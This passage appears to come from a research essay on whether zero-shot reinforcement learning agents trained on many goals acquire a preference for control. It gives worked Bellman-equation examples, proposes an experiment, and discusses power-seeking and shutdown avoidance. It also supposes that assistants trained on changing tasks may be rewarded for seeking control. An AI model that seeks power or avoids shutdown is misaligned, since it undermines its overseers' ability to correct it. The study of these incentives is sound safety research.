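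Estimation errors are a more direct source of a shared preference, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If the three actions at H are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the target for the step from S to H is too high by 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.76 on average. A has only one action, so it has no such bias, and the agent would lean towards H for many different rewards. The bias depends on the number of actions rather than outcomes, so it would be the same if all three actions led to the same state. It should shrink as the estimates improve.

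### If the task could change

FB's training gives the agent no reason to prepare for a different task. In Touati and Ollivier's update, the same z selects the action in the current state and in every later state. Even if the agent that generated the recorded data switched tasks halfway through a run, the update trains each policy as though its task lasts forever. A policy that enters A is not penalized for making the next task impossible.

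Changing this assumption would create an explicit preference for control. Suppose that after each step, with probability p, the agent receives a new random task vector z′, and from then on collects rewards for that task. Write r_z for the reward that z encodes and V(s, z) for the highest Q(s, a, z) over the actions in s. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a, z) = r_z(s) + γ E[(1 − p) V(s′, z) + p V̄(s′)],

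where V̄(s′) is the average of V(s′, z′) over random tasks z′. This is the average optimal value of s′, calculated for an agent whose task can keep changing. Since V̄ doesn't depend on z, the term γp V̄(s′) acts as a bonus for control under every task. With p = 0, it disappears and the ordinary equation returns.

To find the bonus in the fork, take p = 0.1 and independent standard normal rewards:

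- The present task continues with probability 0.9 at each step, so its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- Staying in B under the present task is worth r(B)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 r(B). Rewards for later tasks average 0 there, because the agent can't leave.
- At H, the agent chooses the best of B, C and D for its present task. The best of three rewards averages 0.85, so V̄(H) ≈ 0.81 × 5.26 × 0.85 ≈ 3.6.
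- The bonus for stepping to H is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3.6 ≈ 0.32. The bonus for stepping to A is 0.

If the present reward is 0 everywhere, an ordinary agent has no preference between A and H, but this agent always goes to H. It would give up to 0.32 of its expected return on the present task to do so. The bonus is largest, at about 0.40, when p is near 0.25. It falls to 0 at p = 1, because a task that changes at every step leaves the agent no time to use its choices.

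Drawing a new z in FB's existing update would not be enough to implement this, because the usual value, F·z, applies one reward to all future states. The agent would expect its behaviour to change but still value only the old reward, which creates the opposite preference. At H, a new task might divert the agent from B to C or D, but nothing can move it from A. The next table uses p = 0.1 in both versions with changing tasks and again puts rewards of 1 at A and b at B. In the last row, a new task is equally likely to send the agent from H to B, C or D.

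| What training assumes | Goes to H when b exceeds | First step with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| The task never changes | 1.11 | No preference |
| The task changes, and each new reward counts | 1.14 | H |
| Behaviour changes, but only the old reward counts | 1.19 | No preference |

In the second row, the switching point is slightly higher than for an ordinary agent, despite the bonus. The longer route to B is less attractive when the task may end soon, which alone would raise the switching point to 1.23. The bonus lowers it to 1.14. Over random tasks, the two effects nearly cancel, and the agent goes to A in 26.1% of runs instead of 26.5%. How often an agent visits H is therefore almost no evidence of whether it has an explicit preference for control.

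### A test for option-seeking

No published experiment appears to have measured whether zero-shot agents, or other agents trained on many goals, give up reward for options they do not need, but there is evidence from related settings. *The Veto Variable* says researchers have measured power-seeking in settings that include reinforcement learning in small grid environments, and calls it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. That experiment used a single game's reward, so it can't show the effect of training on many unrelated rewards.

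A direct test could use variants of the fork with 1, 3 or 10 destinations behind H. A corridor before A would make all the routes equally long, and the researchers would balance the data so that every destination was equally common. They would train perhaps 20 FB agents per variant, from different random starting parameters, and run three measurements on each:

- **Random tasks.** With long horizons, the agents should go to H in about 50%, 75% and 91% of runs as the number of destinations rises. This would confirm the counting argument but would not reveal a drive.
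- **The price of control.** With a reward of 1 at A and b at B, the researchers would raise b from 0.5 to 1.5 and record when each agent switches to H. With equal routes, a perfect agent switches at b = 1 in every variant. A preference for control would lower the switching point, and lower it further as unrewarded destinations are added.
- **No reward.** With z = 0 and random tie-breaking, an ordinary agent should choose H half the time in every variant.

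The test also needs agents that have the preference, to check that the measurements can detect it. The researchers could train these agents with tasks that change, using the equation above. Another variant would give H many actions that all lead to B. If those actions lower the switching point as much as ten separate destinations do, the likely cause is estimation error, and training longer or on more data should weaken the effect. An effect that persists in well-trained networks and grows with the number of separate destinations would suggest that shared parameters have generalised a preference for control across tasks. The loss alone does not require such a preference.

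### What follows for training on many goals

AI safety researchers worry that advanced systems will seek power whatever their final goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes this claim under the heading "Many Goals Incentivize Power-Seeking", with examples such as acquiring resources and preventing others from changing the system's goals. One might conclude that training a single system on many goals would instil a general drive for control, because the goals have control in common.

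Training on many goals need not give an agent a general drive for control. Zero-shot agents train on as many goals as any system could, and most of their policies keep options open, but each policy does so only where this increases its own reward. The training loss penalises any policy that gives up return for control it doesn't need. The counting result still matters for safety, because if most rewards favour avoiding shutdown, a carelessly chosen reward will probably favour it too, even if the agent has no general drive for control.

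The conclusion depends on the agent having its complete reward function from the first step. A system that has to discover its goal while acting, or that receives new goals during a long run and is rewarded for all of them, is closer to the agent whose task can change. Training does reward control directly in such a system, because it must act without full information about the goals it will have to serve, which matters more than how many goals there are. An assistant trained on long sessions of changing requests might be an example, if its training score covers the whole session.
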